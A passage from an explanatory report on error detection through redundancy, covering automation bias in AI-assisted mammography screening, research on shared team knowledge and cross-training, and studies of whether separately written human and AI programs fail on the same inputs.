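| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still for fewer than half of the mammograms.

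The harm is probably smaller in practice than in the experiment. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists had to choose the exact category, so being off by one step counted as a failure even if it would not have changed the decision to recall. The figures being compared also come from different mammograms, some of which may have been harder to read than others.

A more recent experiment avoids the last problem by having people read the same scans twice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers worked first without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial system. The final test set had 60 cases, chosen to include many of the system's real errors. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that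 readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With the AI, readers also moved their gaze around those scans slightly less.

False alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy scans that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. A reader can examine a marked spot and reject the alarm. When the AI marks nothing, the reader has no particular place to look and may treat the lack of a mark as a reason to move on.

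Other experiments differ on which readers defer. Readers in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that when an AI falsely flagged aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable with or without the AI.

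The same change in attention can help when the AI is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without it. They spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

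Whether deference does more harm than good therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI fails to mark 10 of every 100 cancers, and the reader catches 39% of those instead of 71%, as in the British experiment. The reader then misses about 3 more cancers. The AI makes up for this if its marks raise the catch rate on the other 90 by about 4 percentage points. In MASAI, radiologists working with AI caught a larger share of cancers than pairs working without it, despite whatever deference there was.

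This is a strong reply if the question is how many cancers a programme finds. It does not show that the person remains a separate check, because the cancers the reader now misses are the ones the AI has missed too.

People don't always defer to the AI, either. In Strasbourg, four other radiologists acted as second readers and could see what the first reader had marked. Their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as greater scrutiny, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. Most of the corrections were of false alarms. Second readers corrected 63% of the false alarms caused by large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those caused by harmless masses.

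The extra scrutiny also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, all of them marked by the AI. Partly for this reason, pairs that began with the AI found 85.2% of cancers, while pairs that began with a radiologist found 90.7%, although the AI and the radiologists had been about equally good at finding cancers on their own. In Stockholm, by contrast, the AI was the better partner, but readers there were not responding to marks that someone else had already made, as the Strasbourg readers were.

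### Letting the person judge first

Supporters of AI checkers would address the problem of deference by hiding the AI's output until the person has recorded a judgement, as in an independent double-check by two nurses. Readers in the 2008 study *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* already worked this way, writing down any abnormalities before they looked at the software's prompts.

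In PRAIM, the AI's safety net displayed an alert 2,233 times after a radiologist had passed a scan as normal. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of those women had cancer, accounting for 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist may have flagged some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not simply deferring to the AI, although some of the rejected alerts may have been right.

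The order was reversed for the "normal" tag, which radiologists could see before they read the scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Among scans that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of the scan's two readers used the AI, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. If radiologists deferred to the tag, that would produce this difference, but the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, respectively, and radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI.

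PRAIM did not compare radiologists who saw a rating before judging with others who saw the same rating afterwards, so its results don't show how much the order matters. ScreenTrustCAD showed that a person and an AI can find more cancers than two people when neither influences the other's first reading. Hiding the AI's answer prevents copying, but a radiologist who expects an alert after any serious oversight may still look less carefully the first time, as some nurses apparently did when they knew a colleague would check too.

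Some arrangements unavoidably reveal the AI's assessment. If a programme assigns two readers only to scans that the AI rates as high-risk, a radiologist who knows they are reading alone also knows that the AI did not rate the scan as high-risk.

Even when first readings are done separately, people must settle the disagreements between them, and they may trust the AI too little when they do. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports how often the consensus panel in ScreenTrustCAD recalled women whose scans only one reader had flagged. When that reader was a radiologist, the panel recalled 14.2% of the women, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. When it was the AI, the panel recalled 4.6%, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. For every 1,000 scans flagged, that is about 5 cancers from 142 recalls for the radiologist and about 10 cancers from 46 recalls for the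 AI. The panel may have undervalued the AI's flags, or those scans may have had fewer signs of cancer that a person could see. Follow-up of the women who were not recalled should help to show which.

These figures also suggest that the study's count of 261 cancers found by one radiologist and the AI may be too high. The count probably includes some cancers that the second radiologist and the AI flagged but the first radiologist did not. If the AI had replaced the second radiologist, those scans would have reached the panel with only the AI's flag. The panel recalled 38.6% of women when the AI and one radiologist agreed, and it might have dismissed more of those scans if only the AI had flagged them.

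The hospital then replaced one radiologist with the AI in 2023, and detection rose while recalls fell, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*. The result is reassuring, but it comes from routine practice, not a randomised comparison. A much larger UK trial, EDITH, is under way and will cover 700,000 women at 30 screening sites. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that the trial is examining whether software can replace the human second reader.

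## How much knowledge team members should share

Two radiologists who read the same mammograms can judge each other's work because they do the same job. In most teams people do different jobs, and someone has to decide how much of a colleague's job each person should learn. Each person needs to know something about a colleague's work to tell when it is wrong. But if everyone learns the same things, they may all make the same mistakes, and learning takes time that they could spend getting better at their own jobs.

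### Knowing the same things, and knowing who knows what

Psychologists study two ways a team can hold knowledge. A *shared mental model* is an understanding of the task and the team that members have in common. *Transactive memory* is specialist knowledge spread among members, and an awareness of who knows what.

The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter shows how the two differ. Bell and Kozlowski recount that engineers at Lockheed Martin supplied thruster data in English units, but the navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked in metric units. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the thrusters' effect by that factor. The spacecraft drifted off course, entered the Martian atmosphere too low and was probably destroyed by friction.

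If both groups had shared just one more fact, which units the figures were in, a navigator could have seen that the figures were wrong without knowing how to build a thruster. With transactive memory, the navigators would have known which engineers to ask, but they had no reason to ask until they suspected something. So a shared mental model should help mainly with detecting an error, and transactive memory with diagnosing and correcting it.

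Each kind of knowledge can also hide errors. People who share a wrong assumption will agree with each other, and people who know who the expert is may accept the expert's mistake. In July 1988, radar operators aboard the USS *Vincennes* misidentified an Iranian airliner as a fighter and reported that it was descending when it was climbing. Bell and Kozlowski describe how these errors spread through the command team, which shot the aircraft down and killed 290 people. There were other causes, but knowing who was watching the radar did not help the team catch those operators' errors.

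Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), in *Is There a “Big Five” in Teamwork?*, argue that team members need shared mental models to monitor each other's work and back each other up. Backing up means helping a colleague do their job, which can include correcting their mistakes.

### What predicts good teamwork

In 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined the results of 65 studies of team knowledge (*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*). In 2017, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues repeated the analysis with 128 studies (*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*). Both analyses looked at how team knowledge correlates with teamwork behaviour, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up, and with performance, such as the final score in a simulation or a supervisor's rating.

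| Correlation with | Shared mental models, 2010 | Transactive memory, 2010 | Shared mental models, 2017 | Transactive memory, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork behaviour | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Performance | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

All the correlations are positive, but they do not show which kind of knowledge a team needs more. Transactive memory predicted performance better in the 2010 analysis, and shared mental models did in the 2017 one. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and more scattered, so they depend more on a common understanding. The change could also be due to differences between the studies. Only four of the original 65 studies measured both kinds of knowledge, so most of the comparison is between different teams doing different tasks.

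The correlations are also moderate. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in performance between teams (0.39 × 0.39). Part of the correlation may arise because people who work well together come to understand each other better.

Researchers can measure a shared mental model by teammates' agreement or by their accuracy, and the difference matters for catching errors. As an example of measuring agreement, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus cite cross-training experiments that Marks and colleagues published in 2002. Participants rated how closely pairs of concepts from the task were related, and software calculated how similar teammates' ratings were. A team in which everyone has the same misconception would score well on this measure, so some researchers instead compare members' answers with an expert's. Accuracy and agreement predicted performance about equally well in the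 2010 analysis (0.34 and 0.30), but only accuracy gives a checker a correct standard to compare the work with.

Neither analysis reports how many errors teams caught. A team can earn a high score by making few errors or by correcting many. The researchers also combined backing up with other behaviours.

Shared knowledge may also matter more in some teams. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), another meta-analysis, found that team knowledge matters most for performance when a team's composition, leadership, structure and technology offer few substitutes for it. On the ships, the third line of position was such a substitute, but no similar check could have exposed the novice's wrong turning point.

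### Experiments that taught people each other's jobs

Sailors learned their colleagues' jobs as they moved through the team. *Cross-training* is the deliberate teaching of colleagues' jobs. Trainers can explain what each colleague does (positional clarification), let people watch the job (positional modelling) or have them do it for a while (positional rotation). Researchers can test whether overlapping knowledge makes a difference by cross-training some teams and not others.

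In *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* (Sabella, 2000), 135 psychology students flew helicopter simulator missions in 45 teams of three. Cross-training by clarification and modelling made members' understanding of the team more accurate and more similar. Teams with a more accurate understanding coordinated better, but similarity alone did not predict coordination. Neither accuracy nor similarity predicted how much or how well members backed each other up.

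That last result is weak evidence against the view that overlapping knowledge helps people correct each other. It counts against the view because backing up mattered in the experiment, where teams that did more of it performed better. But with 45 teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest link. Backing up also includes taking over work from a busy colleague, which doesn't require anyone to notice a mistake.

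Marks and colleagues ran two experiments, with 45 and 49 teams working on computer simulations. Cross-training gave teammates a more similar idea of how the team should interact. Teams with more similar ideas coordinated better, and this explained why they performed better. How thorough the training had to be differed between the two experiments.

Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and Kiekel (2000), in *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, compared full cross-training with a shorter course that covered only teamwork, and with two control conditions. After training, three-person teams flew two simulated helicopter missions. Full cross-training taught people the most about their teammates' jobs, but there was only weak evidence that it improved performance, and even less that the shorter course did. Teams whose members knew more about each other's jobs tended to perform better,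 but this correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between training conditions, because able people may both learn more and fly better.

Cross-training may matter more when people are busy. In *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998) had 40 three-person teams perform a simulated radar task. Rotating people through each other's positions helped when the workload was heavy, probably because busy colleagues have less time to explain what they need.

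Training can also fail to create the overlap. In *Cross-training in virtual teams*, Pryor found that cross-training had no significant effect on how well members of remote teams knew each other's roles, so the fact that it also had no effect on performance provides little evidence about whether such knowledge helps. Pryor suggests that the training may have been too weak or may have given people too much to take in.

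The most favourable result for team members backing each other up comes from naval cadets. *Outcomes of Shared Mental Models of Team Members in Cross Training* compared 12 newly formed teams with 11 experienced ones in the same naval scenarios. The experienced teams performed better and, during cross-training, gave each other more backup. The researchers attribute this to the experienced teams' shared mental models. However, people who have served together may also trust each other more and find it easier to offer help, and the comparison cannot separate these effects from those of shared mental models.

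All these experiments bear on error detection only indirectly, through coordination, backing up and overall performance. Gray (2019) wrote in *Team Error Management Training* that research on errors had largely ignored teams. Gray trained 97 three-person teams and found that teaching them to treat mistakes as useful information helped them adapt more efficiently to new conditions. This study is closer to the subject, but adapting well is different from noticing a colleague's error. A direct test would plant errors in the work, as Westbrook's team did with nurses, and count how many the cross-trained teams caught.

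The training that most improves performance may not be the training that best exposes errors. In a meta-analysis, *Testing Three Team Training Strategies In Intact Teams*, Salas, Nichols and Driskell (2007) concluded that the best training seems to teach people to adapt how they coordinate and to manage with less communication. Researchers first became interested in shared mental models because they noticed that expert teams could often coordinate without talking. But on the ships, people caught errors partly because they overheard numbers they had no immediate use for. A quieter team may work faster but give its members fewer chances to hear a mistake.

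### Six people and twelve elements

A team does not need to teach everyone everything. For example, suppose six people share a job with twelve elements, and each person does two. A person can check an element only if they have learned it and someone else is doing it.

With no overlap, each person learns only their own two elements, so nobody can check anyone else's. With partial overlap, the six people sit in a circle and each also learns the next person's two elements, so everyone learns four and every element has one possible checker. With full overlap, everyone learns all twelve.

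| What each person learns | Elements each person must learn | Elements nobody can check | Elements nobody can check if one person is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own job | 2 | 12 | 12, including 2 that nobody can do |
| Their own job and one colleague's | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Their own job and two colleagues' | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Every job | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Learning one colleague's job removes all the gaps while everyone is present. If one person is away, a colleague can take over that person's two elements, but nobody can check those or the two that the missing person used to check. Learning a second colleague's job solves this. Learning the remaining three doubles the training again and closes no further gaps, although it would help if several people were away at once.

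Full overlap gives each element five possible checkers instead of one. If each independently caught half the errors, only 3% would get past all five, compared with 50% for a single checker. But people have limited attention. Suppose that someone who watches two of a colleague's elements catches half the errors in them, but catches only a tenth when spreading the same attention over ten elements. Five such colleagues together would miss 59% of the errors (0.9⁵), more than the 50% missed by one colleague who concentrates on two elements.

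The table also assumes that people have learned the elements correctly. If all six learned from the same manual and it contained a mistake, the table would still show a checker for every element, but nobody would notice errors that came from the manual.

### The costs of overlap

Even when a team has the right knowledge, its members may not mention it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed that group discussion favours facts that everyone already knew and facts that support what people already prefer. They tested this by having groups choose between candidates in a simulated political caucus. Each member read only part of the information, which made the best candidate look worse than the full information would have. The group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members separately knew.

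Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates the design with three people and two candidates. All three people know the same three facts in favour of candidate B and one in favour of A. Each also knows one more fact in favour of A that the others do not. So each person knows three facts for B and two for A, although together they know four for A and three for B.

Facts that more people know are more likely to come up in discussion, simply because more people can mention them. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time, but a fact that all three know comes up about 66% of the time. On average the group hears about 2.0 facts in favour of B and 1.6 in favour of A, so A looks worse even though nobody is hiding anything. In a group of six, the chance that a fact known to everyone comes up rises to 88%, while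 the chance for a fact known to one person stays at 30%.

This bias matters for catching errors because only one member may know the fact that would expose a mistake. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. They gave half the information to everyone and divided the rest among the members. The groups spent more of their discussion on what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

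When every member of a group in the caucus experiment received all the information, the groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time, so sharing less is not always better. Problems arise when knowledge overlaps only partly, which is the arrangement the six-person example supports. A team that relies on specialists therefore needs a way to hear from each of them, such as asking everyone in turn what they know that the others might not.

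Acting on overlapping knowledge also has drawbacks. *Harmful Help* (Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2008) found that people who back up a teammate neglect their own work. People who receive a lot of help then do less of their own work in a later task, especially if a teammate can see how much they have to do. On the ships, being able to see a colleague's work helped people notice errors in it, but it may also encourage the colleague to rely on them.

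Helping is most useful when one person has too much to do and another has time to spare. Porter, Gogus and Yu (2010) studied 276 business students in 69 teams, about half of which had an uneven workload. In those teams, monitoring each other's work improved performance. Backing each other up helped in fewer situations. The researchers write in their summary for Social Science Space (2011) that it helped most early on, when teams were still learning the task and someone had more work than they could handle. They consider monitoring less demanding than backing each other up.

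This is encouraging for error detection, because noticing and mentioning a mistake takes much less effort than doing a colleague's work, though team members still need to see that work. Bell and Kozlowski argue that people find it harder to monitor each other when they work separately and combine the results at the end, as the two organisations did with the Mars orbiter, than when they work together throughout. Teaching specialists more about each other's jobs will do little good if they see only the finished product.

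### What people need to know about an AI teammate's job

If an AI system took over one of the six jobs in the example, people could check its two elements of knowledge only if someone else kept learning them. Giving all six jobs to copies of one model would create full overlap without extra training, but the copies would all share the same misconceptions.

It is useful for people to know how to do an AI teammate's task and where the system tends to go wrong. Knowing how to do the task lets them recognise a wrong answer, which is probably why experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. People who never learn a task are therefore likely to be poor supervisors of a system that does it.

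Team members need to know more than the task. When they used AI, the experienced British screening readers often missed cancers they could recognise without it, so more training in reading mammograms might not have helped much. Knowing which kinds of cancer the AI was likely to leave unmarked might have helped more.

Choosing which cases to check can catch many more errors if the errors are concentrated. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and 60 of those errors fall among 100 cases of one unusual type. A person has time to redo 100 cases and catches 70% of the errors in them. They would catch 42 errors by redoing the unusual cases, compared with about 7 by choosing cases at random. But they would miss the 40 errors among the other 900 cases, so it would be wise to keep some of the checks random.

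General suspicion is less useful than knowing where the errors are. The second readers in Strasbourg seemed to scrutinise the AI's marks more than a colleague's, and they dismissed real cancers as well as false alarms. They needed to know which marks to doubt, and experience with one kind of false alarm may not help much in recognising another.

Knowledge of a system's weaknesses can also go out of date. After an update like the one in the Norwegian study, which improved the model on some cancers but not others, people who knew the old version's weaknesses would have to learn which ones remained. A human teammate's habits usually change more slowly, and colleagues can often see them change.

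Finally, people need to know what the system based its answer on. The two pilots in the simulator could correct the choice of diversion airport because they went through the facts and options together. If an AI system had chosen the airport and displayed only its name, even a pilot who was an expert in diversions would have had to gather the weather, fuel and runway information again to see that the choice was wrong.

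## Whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs

The researchers on the ships and those in ScreenTrustCAD could not count the errors that everybody missed. In software, researchers can count these errors. Several programmers write a program for the same task without conferring, and researchers run all the programs on a million inputs and compare every output with that of a trusted reference program. AI systems can write programs under the same rules, so researchers can also test whether AI-written programs fail on different inputs from human-written ones.

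### N-version programming

A second identical pump is a useful spare because pumps wear out at more or less random times, but when a program contains a mistake, every copy fails on any input that triggers it, as the two identical computers on Ariane 5 did. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a remedy called *N-version programming*. Several teams (N of them) write their own versions of a program from the same specification, a document that sets out what the program must do. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

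The method assumes that separate teams make different mistakes. Engineers were already relying on this assumption when Knight and Leveson tested it in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed. Neither arrangement helps when both programs give the same wrong answer. Some advocates also argued that voting would make up for less reliable versions, and one suggestion was to get them by mail order from hobbyists.

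### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified missile-defence task. The program receives points from a radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million random inputs. It failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from a reference program's.

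The programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both universities, so misconceptions picked up from a shared teacher are unlikely to explain them. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can measure the angle at one of the points, and the three are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student remembered only one of these cases. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

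However, a shared mistake may rarely make programs fail together, and programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults that did make programs fail together looked unrelated. A hard input can trigger a mistake about angles in one program and a mistake about distances in another.

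The criticisms came mostly from Avizienis and his former students, who argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment, and that their programs failed less often than those in their critics' published experiments. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used a method close to the critics' own, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. But some evidence supports the critics' view that development quality matters. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, cite a 2005 experiment in which better training and a stable specification greatly reduced the number of shared failures. Knight and Leveson also stressed that they had tested only one task, with programs of at most about 1,000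 lines.

Their data show a large benefit from extra versions, although the results are sometimes taken as proof that extra versions are useless. When three of the programs vote, the average failure rate falls from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have reduced it to about 1. Groups of three therefore failed more than thirty times as often as independence predicts, but only about a seventeenth as often as a single program. Someone who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's safety, but would still have been right to use three programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

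### Why programs fail together when their authors never met

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. Their model uses what this report calls case difficulty. A population of programmers could write many different programs for a task, and the difficulty of an input, θ, is the share of those programs that would fail on it. The model treats two separately written programs as independent random draws from that population of programs, so both fail on an input of difficulty θ with probability θ × θ.

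On any one input, then, the failures are independent. But inputs differ in difficulty, and over all of them:

share of inputs on which both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be only the first term, the square of the average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it makes joint failures more common. This is the same two-checker formula given at the beginning, with the average of θ as *q* and the variance of θ as the part that *r* contributes.

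Suppose that a program has a 1% chance of failing on each of 90% of inputs and a 50% chance on each of the other 10%. Its average failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.35% of inputs (5.9% × 5.9%). In this example, they fail together on about 2.5% (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5²), seven times as many. The correlation *r* between their failures is about 0.39, although neither programmer has influenced the other.

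When one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too, because the first failure is a sign that the input is hard. Hard inputs account for 5 of the 5.9 percentage points of failure. So if one program fails, there is an 85% chance that the input is hard, and the other program's chance of failing is about 43% instead of 5.9%. Keeping the programmers apart cannot lower this chance, because the calculation already assumes that they never communicate.

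Shared failures can greatly reduce the benefit of voting even when programs are very reliable. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that failed on 0.02% of inputs on average. Having five programs vote cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if they had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, rather than the five needed under independence.

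Voting can make errors more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a majority of three will get it wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68% of the time. Adding voters helps on inputs that most programs get right and hurts on those that most get wrong. Whether it helps overall depends on how common each kind of input is.

The model explains why failures coincide, but it is little help in predicting how often they will coincide in a new project. Measuring the difficulty of an input would require many separately written programs for the same task, and few organisations can afford even two.

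### When two groups find different inputs hard

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs from two different populations. For example, the two teams might have to use different programming languages or testing methods. Each input then has a separate difficulty for each population, and the chance that both programs fail on it is the product of the two difficulties. Over all inputs, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative.

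In the example above, suppose the second population also fails on 5.9% of inputs, and 10% of inputs are hard for it, but not necessarily the same 10%. The result depends on how many hard inputs the two populations share.

| Share of one population's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Inputs on which both programs fail |
|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.3% |
| One in ten | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

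Chance alone would produce an overlap of one in ten, so that overlap gives the same rate of joint failure as independence. With no overlap, the programs fail together on 0.11% of inputs, a lower rate than independence would give, because each program is reliable on the inputs that are hard for the other.

As with the second reader of mammograms, a partner that makes more errors can still be the better choice if it fails on different inputs. Two programs written by one language model are draws from a single population, so the first version of the probability model applies to them. A person and a language model may belong to different populations, but we need data to know how many of the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other.

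### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents, which write, run and correct programs, to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They used the original specification and again required each program to pass 200 tests before running it on a million inputs. Each of 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, attempted the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the tests.

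Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed, a much larger share than the students' 6 out of 27. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

That is less than four times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students. This comparison can make the AI programs look more independent than they are, because an input counts only once whether two programs fail on it or sixteen. The 21 programs that failed at all form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The figures for each language imply that 16 of the 21 failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. Those 16 included programs in all three languages and from different coding tools.

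The main cause was a mistake about circles. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three given points, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two are the same unless the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would therefore wrongly find that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 6.

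Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition seems hard rather than ambiguous, since a circle either contains the points or it doesn't. The ambiguous part concerned how to measure angles. Some programs by a Gemini model used a different method from the reference program. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them disagree in borderline cases, a problem that four of the students also had. A clearer specification would help with such failures, whoever writes the programs.

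Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Sixty-eight percent of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of the improvement in the average, however, came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures. No group of three failed more than 419 times, so voting almost eliminated that program's effect. Voting did much less about the mistake that 16 programs, a third of the total, shared, because those programs formed a majority in about a quarter of the groups. This may be why voting reduced average failures only threefold here, compared with about seventeenfold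 for the students' programs.

Comparing two programs to find errors would have the same problem. If an engineer picked two of the 48 programs at random, there would be about a one in nine chance that both came from the 16, and comparing their outputs would then probably reveal none of the 419 failures.

The experiment covers a single task, and each combination of model, tool and language produced only one program, so a repeat would give somewhat different counts. The specification has been public for decades, and the models may have learned from the same discussions of it. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible reason for the correlation. Shared training is not a flaw in the experiment if the aim is to learn how AI programmers behave in practice, since they would bring the same training to any other job.

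### Pairing a human's program with an AI system's

Almeida and colleagues had enough programs to measure case difficulty directly, for both people and AI systems. The human programs came from an online judge, a website that automatically tests people's solutions to programming problems. After removing programs that never worked, the researchers were left with between 935 and 15,295 human programs for each of three tasks. They had 14 language models write thousands more for the same tasks in the same four programming languages.

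They then measured how much a second program helps. A pair fails only if both programs fail on the same input, and the improvement is a single program's failure rate divided by a pair's. This measure suits a system in which either program can trigger a safe response, such as shutting down a reactor. If the programs merely disagree, somebody still has to work out which one is right.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers discarded the worst programs from each group until the average failure rates matched. One task, called Factovisors, was to decide whether one number divides the factorial of another. Among programs for this task that failed on an average of 1 input in 100,000, pairing improved reliability 212-fold for two human-written programs, 119-fold for two AI-written programs, and 407-fold for one of each.

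The mixed pair was clearly the best, but its two programs' failures were far from independent. If failures at that rate were independent, adding a second program would bring a 100,000-fold improvement. The mixed pair came much closer to independence on another task, 3n+1, which involves the lengths of certain number sequences. Among programs that failed on 1 input in 10,000, it achieved a 6,342-fold improvement, compared with the 10,000-fold improvement expected from independent failures. Two AI programs achieved a 3,345-fold improvement, and two human programs only a 168-fold one. In some groups of programs for this task, mixed pairs did even better than they would have if their failures were independent.

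Littlewood and Miller's model explains this result, because the inputs that were hard for people were easy for commercial AI models. About three-quarters of the 3n+1 inputs each caused roughly 43% of the human-written programs to fail, but only about 2.5% of the programs written by these AI models.

A team gets this benefit only if it deliberately takes one program of each kind. When the researchers put all 3n+1 programs in one pool and drew two at random, the improvement fell from 6,342-fold to 561-fold, because many pairs then contained two human-written programs.

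Almeida and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. On two of the tasks, more randomness made AI programs complement each other better, though fewer of them worked. On Factovisors, the number of working programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest. More randomness made no difference to how well AI programs complemented human ones. It seems to change which mistakes a model makes without making them more or less like human mistakes.

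On one task, Factors and Factorials, the human programs were more diverse than the AI programs. Pairs of human programs that failed on 1 input in 100,000 achieved a 2,093-fold improvement, compared with 1,206-fold for pairs of AI programs. For 98 of the 99 inputs, more than a fifth of the programs by commercial models failed, although people found 95 of the inputs easy or moderately difficult. The researchers suspect that the models often formatted the output incorrectly even when their calculations were right. If so, a second AI program would often have repeated the first one's mistake.

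Very large improvements can also be misleading. Pairing human programs with programs from smaller models that run on a user's own computer gave an improvement of over 2.9 million on 3n+1. Almeida and colleagues explain that the small models' programs failed so often that the average single failure rate was high, while the pair's reliability came almost entirely from the human program. An organisation that judged partners by this measure could choose a bad one. It should instead compare how often the pair fails with each available partner. The highest figures are also uncertain because they come from groups in which nearly all the programs are perfect, so a few remaining faults decide the result.

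The age of the human code limits how far these results apply to teams today. People wrote it before language models were in common use, so it is a good record of the errors programmers make without AI help. Many programmers now write with an AI system's help, and their programs may contain the system's mistakes as well as their own. A mixed pair might therefore share more failures today than in this experiment. The three problems have also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on solutions to them.

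### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks. Twelve language models wrote programs in five programming languages for 224 problems from programming contests. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

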